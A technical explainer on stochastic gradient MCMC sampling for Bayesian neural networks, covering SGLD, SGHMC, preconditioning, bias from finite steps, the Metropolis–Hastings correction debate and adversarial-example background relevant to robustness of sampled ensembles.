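# Stochastic Gradient MCMC Ensembles: Uncertainty Estimates and Resistance to White-Box Attacks

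## Posterior sampling, uncertainty and adversarial inputs: the background

Stochastic gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo (SG-MCMC) is a family of algorithms for training neural networks. Ordinary training produces one network, but SG-MCMC adds noise of a calculated size to the training steps and saves many networks along the way, each a plausible fit to the training data. To classify a new input, the user averages the outputs of all the saved networks and uses the spread of those outputs to estimate how far to trust the average.

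Stochastic gradient MCMC (SG-MCMC) grew out of Bayesian statistics. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, date the Bayesian treatment of neural networks to work by MacKay and Neal in the first half of the 1990s. They credit Welling and Teh with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), the 2011 method that extended sampling to large datasets. In 2013, researchers found that tiny, deliberate changes to an image can make an accurate network misclassify it. From 2017 onward, several papers claimed that Bayesian neural networks resist such changes, or at least detect them. Judging that claim for SG-MCMC requires some probability theory and an exact account of what the attacker may do.

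### One network where many would fit

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them. The full list of weights is denoted θ. Training searches for a θ that gives a low loss on a dataset D and produces a point estimate, which is a single value for each weight. *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Jospin, Laga and colleagues, 2020) points out that this procedure discards every other setting of the weights. The trained network returns class probabilities for any input, including inputs unlike anything in D. Those probabilities don't indicate whether a different θ, equally good on the training data, would have given a different answer.

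Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, describe modern networks as underspecified because people fit millions of weights to thousands of examples, and the data do not strongly favour any one setting of the weights. Low-loss settings form large connected valleys, and networks from different places in a valley can make different predictions on test inputs. The argument for averaging depends on these differences, since averaging networks that all computed the same function would add nothing.

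Seen this way, ordinary training is a crude Bayesian method that puts all its probability on a single θ. This does little harm where the data constrain the function tightly, but the harm grows as the constraint weakens.

### From the prior to the predictive average

The Bayesian alternative keeps all the settings and weights them. The *prior* p(θ) states how plausible each setting is before any data arrive; a common choice is a Gaussian centred on zero. The *likelihood* p(D|θ) is the probability that a network with weights θ assigns to the training labels, given the training inputs. Bayes' rule combines the two into the *posterior*, the distribution over weights given the data and the prior:

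$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D)}$$

The denominator p(D), known as the evidence, is an integral of the numerator over every possible θ. With millions of dimensions nobody can compute it. Sampling methods get round this by working with the *potential energy*

$$U(\theta) = -\log p(D \mid \theta) - \log p(\theta),$$

so that the posterior is proportional to exp(−U(θ)). The evidence does not depend on θ, so it drops out of the gradient of U and out of any difference between two values of U, and the samplers below need nothing else.

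For a classifier, the −log p(D|θ) term in U is the cross-entropy loss summed over the training set. With a Gaussian prior of variance σ², the −log p(θ) term is the usual weight-decay penalty, ‖θ‖²/2σ², plus a constant. Training with weight decay therefore moves the weights toward a low point of U, whereas a sampler should visit each region of weight space in proportion to its posterior probability. A *mode* is a region of high posterior probability surrounded by regions of low probability, which makes it a valley of U. Its share of the posterior depends on its volume as well as its depth, which is why Wilson and Izmailov expect wide, flat valleys to dominate a Bayesian average even when a narrow valley is deeper.

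For a new input x, the ideal prediction averages over the whole posterior. In practice one draws S networks θ₁, …, θ_S and takes the mean of their class probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\,p(\theta \mid D)\,d\theta \;\approx\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, \theta_s)$$

This is the *predictive average*, and the predicted label is the class with the largest mean probability. Averaging the networks' weights instead of their probabilities would give one new network that behaves quite differently.

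### Samplers, variational inference and deep ensembles

A Markov chain sampler produces a sequence of weight settings in which each new setting depends only on the one before it. The rule for moving between settings is designed to make the posterior the chain's stationary distribution, so that in the long run the share of time the chain spends in each region equals that region's posterior probability. The classic rule, introduced by Metropolis and colleagues in 1953, proposes a small random change and accepts it with probability min(1, exp(U(old) − U(new))). It always accepts changes that lower U and sometimes accepts changes that raise it. If a proposal is rejected, the chain stays at the current setting and counts it again. Because the changes are small and random, the chain follows a random walk, which needs very many steps to travel far in a high-dimensional space.

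Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) makes much longer moves. Neal (2011), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, explains it with a frictionless puck sliding over a hilly surface whose height is U. The sampler gives each weight an artificial momentum, drawn afresh from a Gaussian before each move, and defines a total energy E(θ, r) = U(θ) + ½rᵀM⁻¹r, where r is the vector of momenta and M a matrix of masses. It then simulates the motion in "leapfrog" steps of length h:

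$$r \leftarrow r - \tfrac{h}{2}\nabla U(\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + h\,M^{-1}r, \qquad r \leftarrow r - \tfrac{h}{2}\nabla U(\theta)$$

After a number of these steps, a Metropolis test accepts or rejects the end point, now using E instead of U. If the motion were simulated exactly, E would be conserved and every proposal would be accepted. Leapfrog steps conserve E approximately, so even a distant proposal has a good chance of being accepted. In Neal's one-dimensional example, where the true path is a circle, the simpler Euler method diverges to infinity. Full-batch HMC computes ∇U over the entire dataset at every step, and Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, put its practical limit at a few hundred thousand weights. Within that limit, it is the usual reference for accurate posterior sampling.

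Variational inference (VI) replaces sampling by optimization. One picks a family of simple distributions q(θ), most often Gaussians that treat every weight as independent, and looks for the member closest to the posterior, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖p). The unknown evidence again drops out, since minimizing that divergence amounts to maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(D \mid \theta)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big),$$

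which rewards fit to the data and penalizes distance from the prior. With independent Gaussians the network needs a mean and a variance for each weight, twice the usual number of parameters. Prediction then works as before: draw several networks from q and average. The limit of VI is its family. A single Gaussian has one peak, so it cannot represent a posterior with several separate modes however long the optimization runs.

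A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained independently from different random starting points, without sampling from the posterior. Researchers disagree about whether this counts as Bayesian. Wilson and Izmailov regard it as an effective way to approximate the integral for the predictive average, and they argue that doing this well does not require faithful posterior samples. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, accept deep ensembles as a strong baseline but argue that they validly approximate the posterior only in special cases. These positions are compatible, because an ensemble can approximate the predictive average well without accurately approximating the posterior distribution over weights.

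SG-MCMC methods are samplers that estimate ∇U from small batches of data. The simplest, SGLD, adds Gaussian noise to each gradient step. Sommer and Rügamer say that sampling from a good starting point now takes roughly as long as the optimization used to find that point, whereas with older methods and software it took 10 or 100 times as long. Their paper advocates sampling, but they acknowledge that most current uses involve networks with millions of weights, not billions.

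### Two kinds of uncertainty

A prediction of 50% for each of two classes can come about in very different ways. The sampled networks may all agree that the input is ambiguous, as with a badly smudged digit. Or half of them may be sure of one class and half sure of the other. The usual way to tell these cases apart uses entropy, $\mathcal{H}(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, which is zero when one class has probability 1 and largest when all classes are equally likely. Writing $p_s$ for the probabilities from network s and $\bar p$ for their mean,

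$$\underbrace{\mathcal{H}(\bar p)}_{\text{total uncertainty}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\mathcal{H}(p_s)}_{\text{expected data uncertainty}} + \underbrace{I(y;\theta)}_{\text{model uncertainty}}$$

The middle term is the average entropy of the individual networks. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that once a network is fixed, there is no uncertainty about which network is right, so the remaining entropy must come from the data. This is the *aleatoric* part. The last term, the *epistemic* part, is the mutual information between the label and the weights. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes it as the reduction in uncertainty about the label that would come from learning the true weights. In an ensemble, one computes it by subtraction.

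Two members and two classes are enough to see it work. The values are in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

| Member 1 | Member 2 | Total | Expected data uncertainty | Model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

The top two rows have the same average prediction, (0.5, 0.5), so they have the same total entropy, log 2 = 0.693. In the top row, each member is confident and has an entropy of 0.325, which leaves 0.368 for disagreement. In the middle row, each member's entropy equals the total, so disagreement is zero. The bottom row shows confident agreement, and its entropy and disagreement values would be the same if both members were confident in the wrong class.

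Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, questioned both mutual information as a measure and the assumption that total uncertainty can be split into a sum. One objection is that mutual information is not highest under complete ignorance. For example, ignorance about a two-class problem can be represented by a large ensemble whose members' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The total is again 0.693, but the average member entropy is 0.5, so model uncertainty is 0.193, about half the figure for the two disagreeing members in the table.

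*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists this among several defects and splits the variance class by class instead of using entropy. For class 1 in the top row, the total variance of 0.25 divides into 0.09 from the data and 0.16 from disagreement; in the middle row, all 0.25 comes from the data. The two measures therefore agree on simple cases. Gillis and Trappenberg caution that the split is a modelling convention with either measure, since the same variability can count as data uncertainty under one choice of model and as model uncertainty under another.

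### Adversarial inputs and what the attacker knows

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) first reported them in deep networks, as images that people could not distinguish from regular ones. Its tentative explanation was that such inputs are extremely improbable yet lie close to almost every test image, as rational numbers lie close to every real number.

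Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simpler account. Adding a change η to the input of a linear unit with weight vector w shifts its output by w·η. If no entry of η may exceed ε in size, the shift is largest when η = ε·sign(w). It then equals εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has n = 3,072. If ε = 8/255 and m = 0.1, the output shifts by about 9.6, although no pixel value changes by more than about 3% of its range. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect because its contributions cancel on average. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers make them behave nearly linearly so that they are easy to train.

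The *perturbation budget* ε is the most an attack may change any entry of the original input x, so an altered input x′ must satisfy ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε. A robustness figure is hard to interpret without its budget. Feng and colleagues list the usual budgets, for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, as 0.3 for MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.1 for FashionMNIST (items of clothing) and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs).

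A claim of robustness means little without a statement of what the attacker knows. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows the architecture, all the weights and the rule for turning outputs into a decision. For a Bayesian model, the attacker can also sample from the posterior, and *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) adds knowledge of the prior. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights, but may query the model and observe its outputs, or build adversarial examples on a substitute network, which often transfer to the target. Both are *evasion* attacks, which change inputs after training. Poisoning, where the attacker corrupts the training data, is a separate problem.

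With the weights in hand, the attacker can compute the gradient of the loss L with respect to the input. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, spends the whole budget in one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here y is the correct label. In practice the attacker also clips the result to valid pixel values, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, this one-step attack gave a maxout network an error rate of 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% on its mistakes.

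FGSM trusts a gradient taken at the original image, and the loss surface may bend before the step ends. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The projection Π_ε moves any entry that differs from its original value by more than ε back to the edge of the budget. PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at different altered images but with very similar losses, and Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

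*Robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after a stated attack. For a single four-layer convolutional network on MNIST at ε = 0.3, Feng and colleagues measured 99.3% on clean images, 37% after FGSM and 1% after 40 steps of PGD. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the network's robustness. Any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, since a better attack within the same budget can lower it.

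### Two hopes for sampled ensembles

One hope is that averaging predictions keeps the label correct under attack, because if each network has its own weaknesses, a change that fools one should leave most of the others unaffected. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a version of this idea in 2014. They trained twelve maxout networks on MNIST from different random seeds and attacked them with FGSM at ε = 0.25. The ensemble's error rate was 87.9% when the attack targeted one member and 91.1% when it targeted the whole ensemble, no better than the 89.4% for a single network. The networks evidently shared most of their weaknesses. They formed a deep ensemble, however, so the result leaves open whether samples from a posterior would differ from one another in more useful ways.

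The other hope is that disagreement among the sampled networks can reveal an attack even when the predicted label is wrong. The networks agree near the training data because the data constrain their predictions there. On this view, an adversarial input lies away from the data, so the predictions should diverge and model uncertainty should rise. The system could then decline to answer when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold and refer the case to a person.

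Robustness and detection can fail separately. An ensemble that mislabels every attacked image is still useful if it flags them all, and one that labels most of them correctly may not flag the rest. Feng and colleagues found in 2024 that both robustness and detection failed for HMC and for three variational methods, but they did not evaluate SG-MCMC. A white-box attacker can also target detection. Arce and colleagues designed attacks that steer the entire predictive distribution toward one the attacker chooses, so the attacker can aim for a wrong label and low entropy together. A successful attack would produce a distribution like the bottom row of the table, with probability 0.9 on the wrong class.

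## How SGLD and SGHMC draw network weights

Both samplers simulate a particle that slides downhill on an energy surface while random collisions jostle it. In its simplest form, the Langevin equation describes the motion:

$$d\theta = -\nabla U(\theta)\,dt + \sqrt{2}\,dW$$

The ∇U term pulls the weights toward low potential energy U. W is Brownian motion, and the term √2 dW adds Gaussian noise of variance 2t to each weight over a time t. In the long run the two effects balance, and *Control Variates for Stochastic Gradient MCMC* (2017) points out that the equation's stationary distribution is exactly the posterior. A computer has to advance the equation in finite steps, which introduces error.

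### From the Langevin equation to SGLD

Over a short time α the pull changes θ by about −α∇U(θ), and the jostling adds Gaussian noise of variance 2α. This gives a gradient descent step plus noise, but ∇U still requires a pass over all N training examples. Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, replaced ∇U with an estimate from a random batch of n examples:

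$$\nabla\tilde U(\theta) = -\frac{N}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla\log p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta) - \nabla\log p(\theta)$$

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\nabla\tilde U(\theta) + \sqrt{2\alpha}\,\xi, \qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$$

The factor N/n scales the batch's contribution up to the size of the whole dataset. Without it, a sampler using batches of 100 would weigh the data against the prior as if the dataset had only 100 examples. Most training code averages the loss over the batch, so its learning rate equals αN. With N = 50,000, a learning rate of 0.1 corresponds to α = 2 × 10⁻⁶.

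Papers define the step size differently. Welling and Teh multiply the gradient by η/2 and add noise with variance η, so their η equals 2α. Step sizes below are values of α unless identified as a source's own setting.

Each SGLD step contains injected noise with variance 2α, as the Langevin equation requires, and noise from the random choice of batch with variance α²V, where V is the variance of ∇Ũ. As α shrinks, the batch noise vanishes faster than the injected noise. *Functional Stochastic Gradient MCMC for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wu, Xuan and Lu, 2024) gives this as the reason SGLD can omit a correction step. Welling and Teh used the ratio of batch variance to injected variance, αV/2, to decide when to start saving samples. It should be far below 1 in every direction, which requires a small α because V grows as N²/n. Suppose N = 50,000, n = 500, and single-example gradients have a variance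 of 0.01 in their noisiest direction. Then V is 50,000, and α must shrink to 4 × 10⁻⁷ to bring the ratio down to 0.01.

At larger steps, the batch noise dominates and the algorithm behaves like ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Welling and Teh saw both phases in a two-parameter problem with 100 data points and a posterior with two modes. They reduced α from 0.005 to 0.00005 over 10,000 passes through the data, using one point at a time, and the samples matched the true posterior closely. They estimated that a chain at the threshold step size needs on the order of N/n steps to cross the posterior, which is one full pass through the data.

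### Burn-in, autocorrelation and effective sample size

A chain that starts from random weights spends its early steps in regions of negligible posterior probability. Users discard these steps, called the *burn-in*. They often also *thin* the rest, for example by keeping only every hundredth network. In *Adaptive Stepsizing for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Rajpal, Leimkuhler and Jiang (2025) ran their samplers on MNIST for 200 epochs (passes through the training set). They saved a network every 100 batches, for a stated total of 1,000, and discarded the first 100 epochs as burn-in.

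Neighbouring samples resemble each other, so a thousand of them carry less information than a thousand independent draws. The *autocorrelation* ρ_k is the correlation between a quantity at one step and the same quantity k steps later. For a chain of T steps, the *effective sample size* is

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{T}{1 + 2\sum_{k\ge 1}\rho_k}.$$

For example, if a model has one weight θ and U = θ²/2, the posterior is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The gradient is θ, so each SGLD step multiplies the weight by 1 − α and adds noise. The autocorrelation at lag k is (1 − α)^k, which makes the denominator in the effective sample size formula (2 − α)/α. With α = 0.1, one effective sample takes 19 steps, so a chain of 1,000 steps is equivalent to about 53 independent draws. With α = 0.01, the same chain is equivalent to about five.

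Thinning saves disk space and prediction time but cannot raise the effective sample size. Sommer and Rügamer object to thinning indiscriminately. Because disk space is cheap, they would store nearly every sample and then compress the collection into a smaller, more informative set. Some compression is necessary because each saved network needs its own forward pass at prediction time. They estimate that prediction with a modern sampled network can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as with an ordinary one.

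### What a finite step costs

For SGLD to converge to the posterior, the step sizes must shrink in a particular way:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\alpha_t = \infty, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\alpha_t^2 < \infty$$

An infinite sum of steps lets the chain travel any distance. A finite sum of squared steps keeps the accumulated batch noise finite, while the accumulated injected noise grows without limit. A constant step violates the condition on squares, and a step that falls as 1/t² violates the condition on the sum. The usual choice is α_t = a(b + t)^(−γ) with 0.5 < γ ≤ 1. Welling and Teh argued informally that such a schedule leads the chain to the posterior, and *Stochastic gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2019), a review of these methods, gives a formal justification.

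The decaying step size slows the sampler. With γ = 0.55, the step size shrinks by a factor of about 2,000 over a million steps, and by then successive samples are nearly identical. Welling and Teh proposed weighting each sample by its step size so that the many near-identical later samples don't dominate the average. They also suggested holding the step size constant once it is small enough. *Federated Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2020) describes constant step sizes as common in practice.

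A constant step leaves a permanent bias, and the one-weight example shows its size. Suppose the gradient carries batch noise of variance s². In the long run the variance v of the weight has to reproduce itself from one step to the next:

$$v = (1-\alpha)^2 v + \alpha^2 s^2 + 2\alpha \quad\Longrightarrow\quad v = \frac{2+\alpha s^2}{2-\alpha}$$

| Step α | Variance with s² = 0 | Variance with s² = 10 | Steps per effective sample |
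|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.58 | 19 |
| 0.01 | 1.005 | 1.06 | 199 |
| 0.001 | 1.0005 | 1.006 | 1,999 |

The true variance is 1. At α = 0.1, the finite step alone inflates the sampled variance by 5%, and batch noise raises the excess to 58%. The samples therefore spread too widely, and the estimated uncertainty about the weight is too high in this example. Reducing the step tenfold cuts the bias about tenfold, but each effective sample then takes ten times as much computation.

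Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Cyclical Stochastic Gradient MCMC for Bayesian Deep Learning*, bound the bias of SGLD after K steps by a multiple of 1/(α₀K) + α₀, where α₀ is the step size at the start of each cycle in a repeating schedule. A larger α₀ shrinks the first term but increases the second, while a longer run shrinks only the first. Setting α₀ = 1/√K makes the two terms equal, and halving the bound then takes four times as many steps.

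These drawbacks weaken the case for small batches somewhat. According to *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2018), plain SGLD needs at least as much computation as Langevin sampling with full gradients to reach a given precision. One remedy is a *control variate*. The sampler computes the full gradient once at a reference point, such as the posterior mode, and uses batches only to estimate how the gradient at θ differs from it. This reduces V when the chain stays near the reference point. But a network's chain may move far from any such point, and in 2018 the detailed theory for several of these schemes covered only posteriors with a single peak.

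An average bias also obscures occasional severe failures. *Austerity in MCMC Land* (2013) describes a distribution with a valley of low probability and very steep gradients beside its mode. The injected noise occasionally pushed SGLD into the valley, where the large gradient threw the chain off track, even at a step setting of 5 × 10⁻⁶. Much smaller steps would have avoided this, but the chain would have explored very slowly.

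### SGHMC and the purpose of friction

SGLD explores by a random walk, which HMC's momentum avoids. Using the batch gradient in HMC's leapfrog steps reduces its computation, but Chen, Fox and Guestrin (2014) showed in *Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* that the result can be arbitrarily bad. For Neal's frictionless puck, batch noise acts like a random wind that keeps adding energy. With no friction to remove that energy, the puck climbs to places it should almost never visit. Chen and colleagues proved that the entropy of the puck's distribution keeps rising, which suggests a drift toward a uniform distribution over weight space.

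Their solution, SGHMC, adds friction:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + v, \qquad v \leftarrow (1-c)\,v - \alpha\nabla\tilde U(\theta) + \sqrt{2(c-\hat b)\,\alpha}\;\xi$$

Here v is a velocity, c is the friction coefficient, and b̂ = αV̂/2 corrects for batch noise, using an estimate V̂ of its variance. For small steps, the velocity should have variance α. Friction removes about 2cα of variance at each step, and batch noise adds α²V. The injected noise supplies the difference, 2cα − α²V̂, which keeps the variance at about α if V̂ is right. If V̂ is too low, the injected noise is too large, and the samples again spread too widely.

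Nobody knows V exactly for a neural network. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) explains that the user therefore sets the friction by hand and accepts some bias. This bias fades as the step size shrinks, because the injected noise comes to dominate. The simplest choice is b̂ = 0. Also setting c = 1 erases the old velocity and turns the update into SGLD. Without injected noise, the SGHMC update is ordinary gradient descent with momentum 1 − c, so Chen and colleagues borrow friction values such as 0.01 or 0.1 from experience with that optimizer.

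In a test on U = θ²/2 with gradient noise of variance 4, SGHMC stayed within bounds over 15,000 steps, while the version without friction spiralled outward. Redrawing the momentum from time to time also contained the spiral, but that variant sampled the wrong distribution on a double-well test problem. On two Gaussian variables with correlation 0.9, SGHMC estimated the covariance more accurately than SGLD and had far lower autocorrelation, because momentum carried it along the narrow ridge of the distribution. On a film-rating model with two million samples from each method, however, the prediction errors were nearly equal, at 0.8411 for SGHMC and 0.8412 for SGLD.

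### Preconditioning

Momentum helps with ridges, but both samplers still apply one step size to every weight. Suppose U has curvature 10,000 along one weight and 1 along another. The steep direction becomes unstable if α exceeds 0.0002. At that step size the flat direction needs about 10,000 steps for one effective sample. Preconditioning rescales the directions with a positive-definite matrix P:

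$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha P\,\nabla\tilde U(\theta) + \sqrt{2\alpha}\,P^{1/2}\xi$$

P has to act on both the gradient and the noise to keep them balanced. A diagonal P gives each weight its own scale. Preconditioned SGLD (pSGLD) computes these scales from a running average of squared gradients, as the RMSProp optimizer does. A diagonal P ignores correlations between weights. The Fisher information matrix captures them by measuring how strongly the network's output probabilities respond to joint changes in the weights, but it is far too large to invert for a real network.

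The Kronecker-factored approximation keeps one block of the matrix per layer and approximates each block as a product A ⊗ G. A is the covariance of the layer's inputs, and G is the covariance of the loss gradients at its outputs. The inverse is A⁻¹ ⊗ G⁻¹, so inverting the block only requires inverting the two smaller matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has 10¹² entries, while A and G have 10⁶ each.

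When P changes with θ, as it does in pSGLD, the chain spends more time where its steps are small. In one dimension, it converges to a density proportional to the posterior divided by P(θ). An extra term containing the derivatives of P corrects this. Rajpal and colleagues note that pSGLD and its relatives omit the term because of the computation it requires, and that the omission biases them unless P is nearly constant wherever the posterior has most of its mass.

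*Scalable Natural Gradient Langevin Dynamics in Practice* (Palacci and Hess, 2018) compared plain, diagonal and Kronecker-factored versions of SGLD on MNIST, using a small convolutional network, batches of 512 and 10 epochs of training. The chains mixed poorly, with low effective sample sizes, and almost none of the weights had become stationary. Longer runs and faster step-size decay did not help. In the paper's other tests, training at a fixed learning rate with no injected noise did about as well as the Langevin methods.

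The result is discouraging for plain SGLD but provides little evidence about preconditioning. To separate the two effects, Palacci and Hess applied P to the noise but not to the gradient, and the resulting chain does not target the posterior. Ten epochs also amount to only about 1,200 steps. Convergence is hard to judge as well, because Sommer and Rügamer consider checks on individual weights uninformative for neural networks, where different weight settings can compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units changes the weights without changing any prediction. They add that checks on the predictions can give good scores to chains that are misleadingly alike.

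### The dispute over the Metropolis–Hastings correction

The standard way to correct discretization error is to treat each step as a proposal and accept or reject it with the Metropolis–Hastings test, which extends the Metropolis rule to proposals that favour some directions over others. The test compares the posterior density at the current and proposed points, and the probability of proposing the move with that of proposing its reverse. Applying it to Langevin steps gives the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm. *Consistency and fluctuations for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (2014) explains that SGLD omits the test because the test, like the exact gradient, requires computation over the entire dataset at every step.

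Garriga-Alonso and Fortuin (2021) proved in *Exact Langevin Dynamics with Stochastic Gradients* that the acceptance probability of SGHMC is always zero for any step size above zero. A step draws a new momentum m′ and moves the weights by an amount proportional to m′. Retracing the step would mean moving back by an amount proportional to the old momentum m. The distances match only if m′ = m, which has probability zero because m′ contains fresh Gaussian noise. Users therefore cannot correct SGHMC with an accept-reject test, or even use the acceptance rate to gauge their error.

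Garriga-Alonso and Fortuin recommend an older scheme that splits each step symmetrically: a partial refresh of the momentum, half a gradient step, the move, another half gradient step, and another partial refresh. This sequence is reversible, so the test works. The test can also be delayed. A sampler might run for 10 epochs on batches, then use one more epoch for a single test covering all 10. They conclude that the field should "demand correctness from our samplers".

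In their own measurements with a ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, the acceptance probability came close to 1 only at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, far below common practice. Sommer and Rügamer cite the same paper for the opposite conclusion, arguing that strict correction in high dimensions rejects almost every proposal and leaves too few distinct samples. They think that with a small enough step, a poor starting point and a shortage of samples usually do more damage than discretization.

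The one-weight example with s² = 10 shows how much depends on that condition. Suppose we estimate the variance from 1,000 steps after burn-in. At α = 0.1, the bias is 0.58 and the random error is roughly 0.2, so discretization and batch noise are the main problem, and more samples would not help. At α = 0.01, the bias is 0.055 and the random error is nearly 0.5, which is the situation Sommer and Rügamer describe. Running that chain for 100,000 steps reduces the random error to about the level of the bias, after which the bias matters again.

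Their claim is therefore plausible for the short runs with small steps that are usually used for neural networks, but the samplers do not guarantee it. It is also hard to check in a given case, because these samplers omit the test that is usually used to gauge discretization error. Sommer and Rügamer concede that nobody can guarantee convergence for large networks on a realistic budget, and that SG-MCMC is highly sensitive to batch size, step size and noise level.

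### Step sizes that adapt to the gradient

Rajpal and colleagues try to reduce the sensitivity to step size without the bias of pSGLD. Their sampler, SA-SGLD, tracks a running average of the squared gradient norm. It shortens the step where the average is high and lengthens it where the average is low, within fixed limits. Every weight gets the same step size, so the only distortion is that the chain takes more steps in steep regions. Weighting each sample by its step size corrects this without requiring derivatives of a matrix. The remaining bias is proportional to the base step size, as with ordinary SGLD.

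On MNIST, with a three-layer fully connected network and batches of 100, SA-SGLD showed no gain over SGLD under a Gaussian prior, with test accuracies of 95.25% and 95.23%. Under a horseshoe prior, which presses most weights toward zero but lets a few stay large, SA-SGLD raised accuracy from 98.03% to 98.12%. It also lowered the negative log-likelihood, which penalizes confident mistakes, from 0.086 to 0.080, with reported spreads of 0.004 and 0.003. Rajpal and colleagues attribute the difference to the sharply curved funnels that this prior creates in the posterior. The improvement is small, and they write the predictive estimate in this experiment as a plain average, but their guarantee applies only to the weighted average. The clearer benefit is stability, since SGLD diverged at step settings between 0.45 and 0.55, while SA-SGLD still worked at an average step of 0.5.

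### Mini-batch microcanonical sampling

Microcanonical Langevin sampling changes the dynamics themselves. The particle moves at constant speed in a direction u, a vector of length 1, and the gradient only steers it:

$$d\theta = u\,dt, \qquad du = (I - uu^{\top})\left(-\frac{\nabla U(\theta)}{d-1}\,dt + \kappa\,dW\right)$$

Here d is the number of weights, κ sets the amount of noise, and the factor I − uuᵀ removes any component along u, which keeps the speed fixed. In this system, noise of any size leaves the stationary distribution unchanged if it is equally strong in all directions, so no friction is needed to compensate. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, asked whether batch noise could replace the injected noise entirely.

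The sampler can still draw from the posterior if batch noise is equally strong in all directions, but real batch noise is not. Uneven noise provably shifts the stationary distribution away from the posterior. The proposed remedy estimates the noise level of each weight's gradient with moving averages and rescales the weights to make the noise even. It was tested on a ten-dimensional Gaussian with very unequal widths, with artificial noise added to the gradients. The figures are squared errors in the average of θ², relative to the variance of θ², so lower is better.

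| Gradient noise | Microcanonical, no rescaling | Microcanonical, rescaled | SGLD | SGHMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in all directions | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.033 | 0.095 |
| Unequal across weights | 0.245 | 0.038 | 0.184 | 0.186 |
| Unequal and correlated | 0.502 | 0.055 | 0.189 | 0.235 |
| Varying with position | 0.157 | 0.093 | 0.328 | 0.331 |

Correlated noise made the new sampler less accurate than SGLD, but rescaling reduced its error to less than a third of SGLD's. Full gradients gave an error of 0.0001, so all the batch methods were still far from exact. On a curved-valley test function with correlated noise, the rescaled sampler and SGLD had similar errors, 0.070 and 0.074.

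On a larger network, a ResNet-7 with 428,000 weights, the sampler diverged at every fixed step size that Sommer and colleagues tried, with or without rescaling. Exact microcanonical motion conserves energy, so any change in energy during a step measures the numerical error of that step. The final version, pSMILE, keeps running statistics of these changes. When a change exceeds the estimated 98th percentile, pSMILE cancels the step and sets the momentum to zero; smaller deviations raise or lower the step size by 2%. Sommer and colleagues describe the cancellation rule as a replacement for the Metropolis–Hastings test that takes less compute. Performance collapsed without the rule, but the rule does not make the samples exact. Sommer and colleagues also treat the rescaling as locally constant and omit its derivative term, the same shortcut that biases pSGLD.

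In practice, pSMILE's advantage is that it tolerates a badly chosen step size. On a small language model with 10.8 million weights, Sommer and colleagues varied the initial step size over four orders of magnitude. pSMILE improved on a deep ensemble at every setting, while SGHMC failed badly at some. With tuned settings, the methods perform more similarly. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, ensembles of chains reached 91.35% accuracy with pSMILE, 91.04% with SGHMC and 91.40% with cSGLD, which is SGLD with a step size that repeatedly jumps up and decays.

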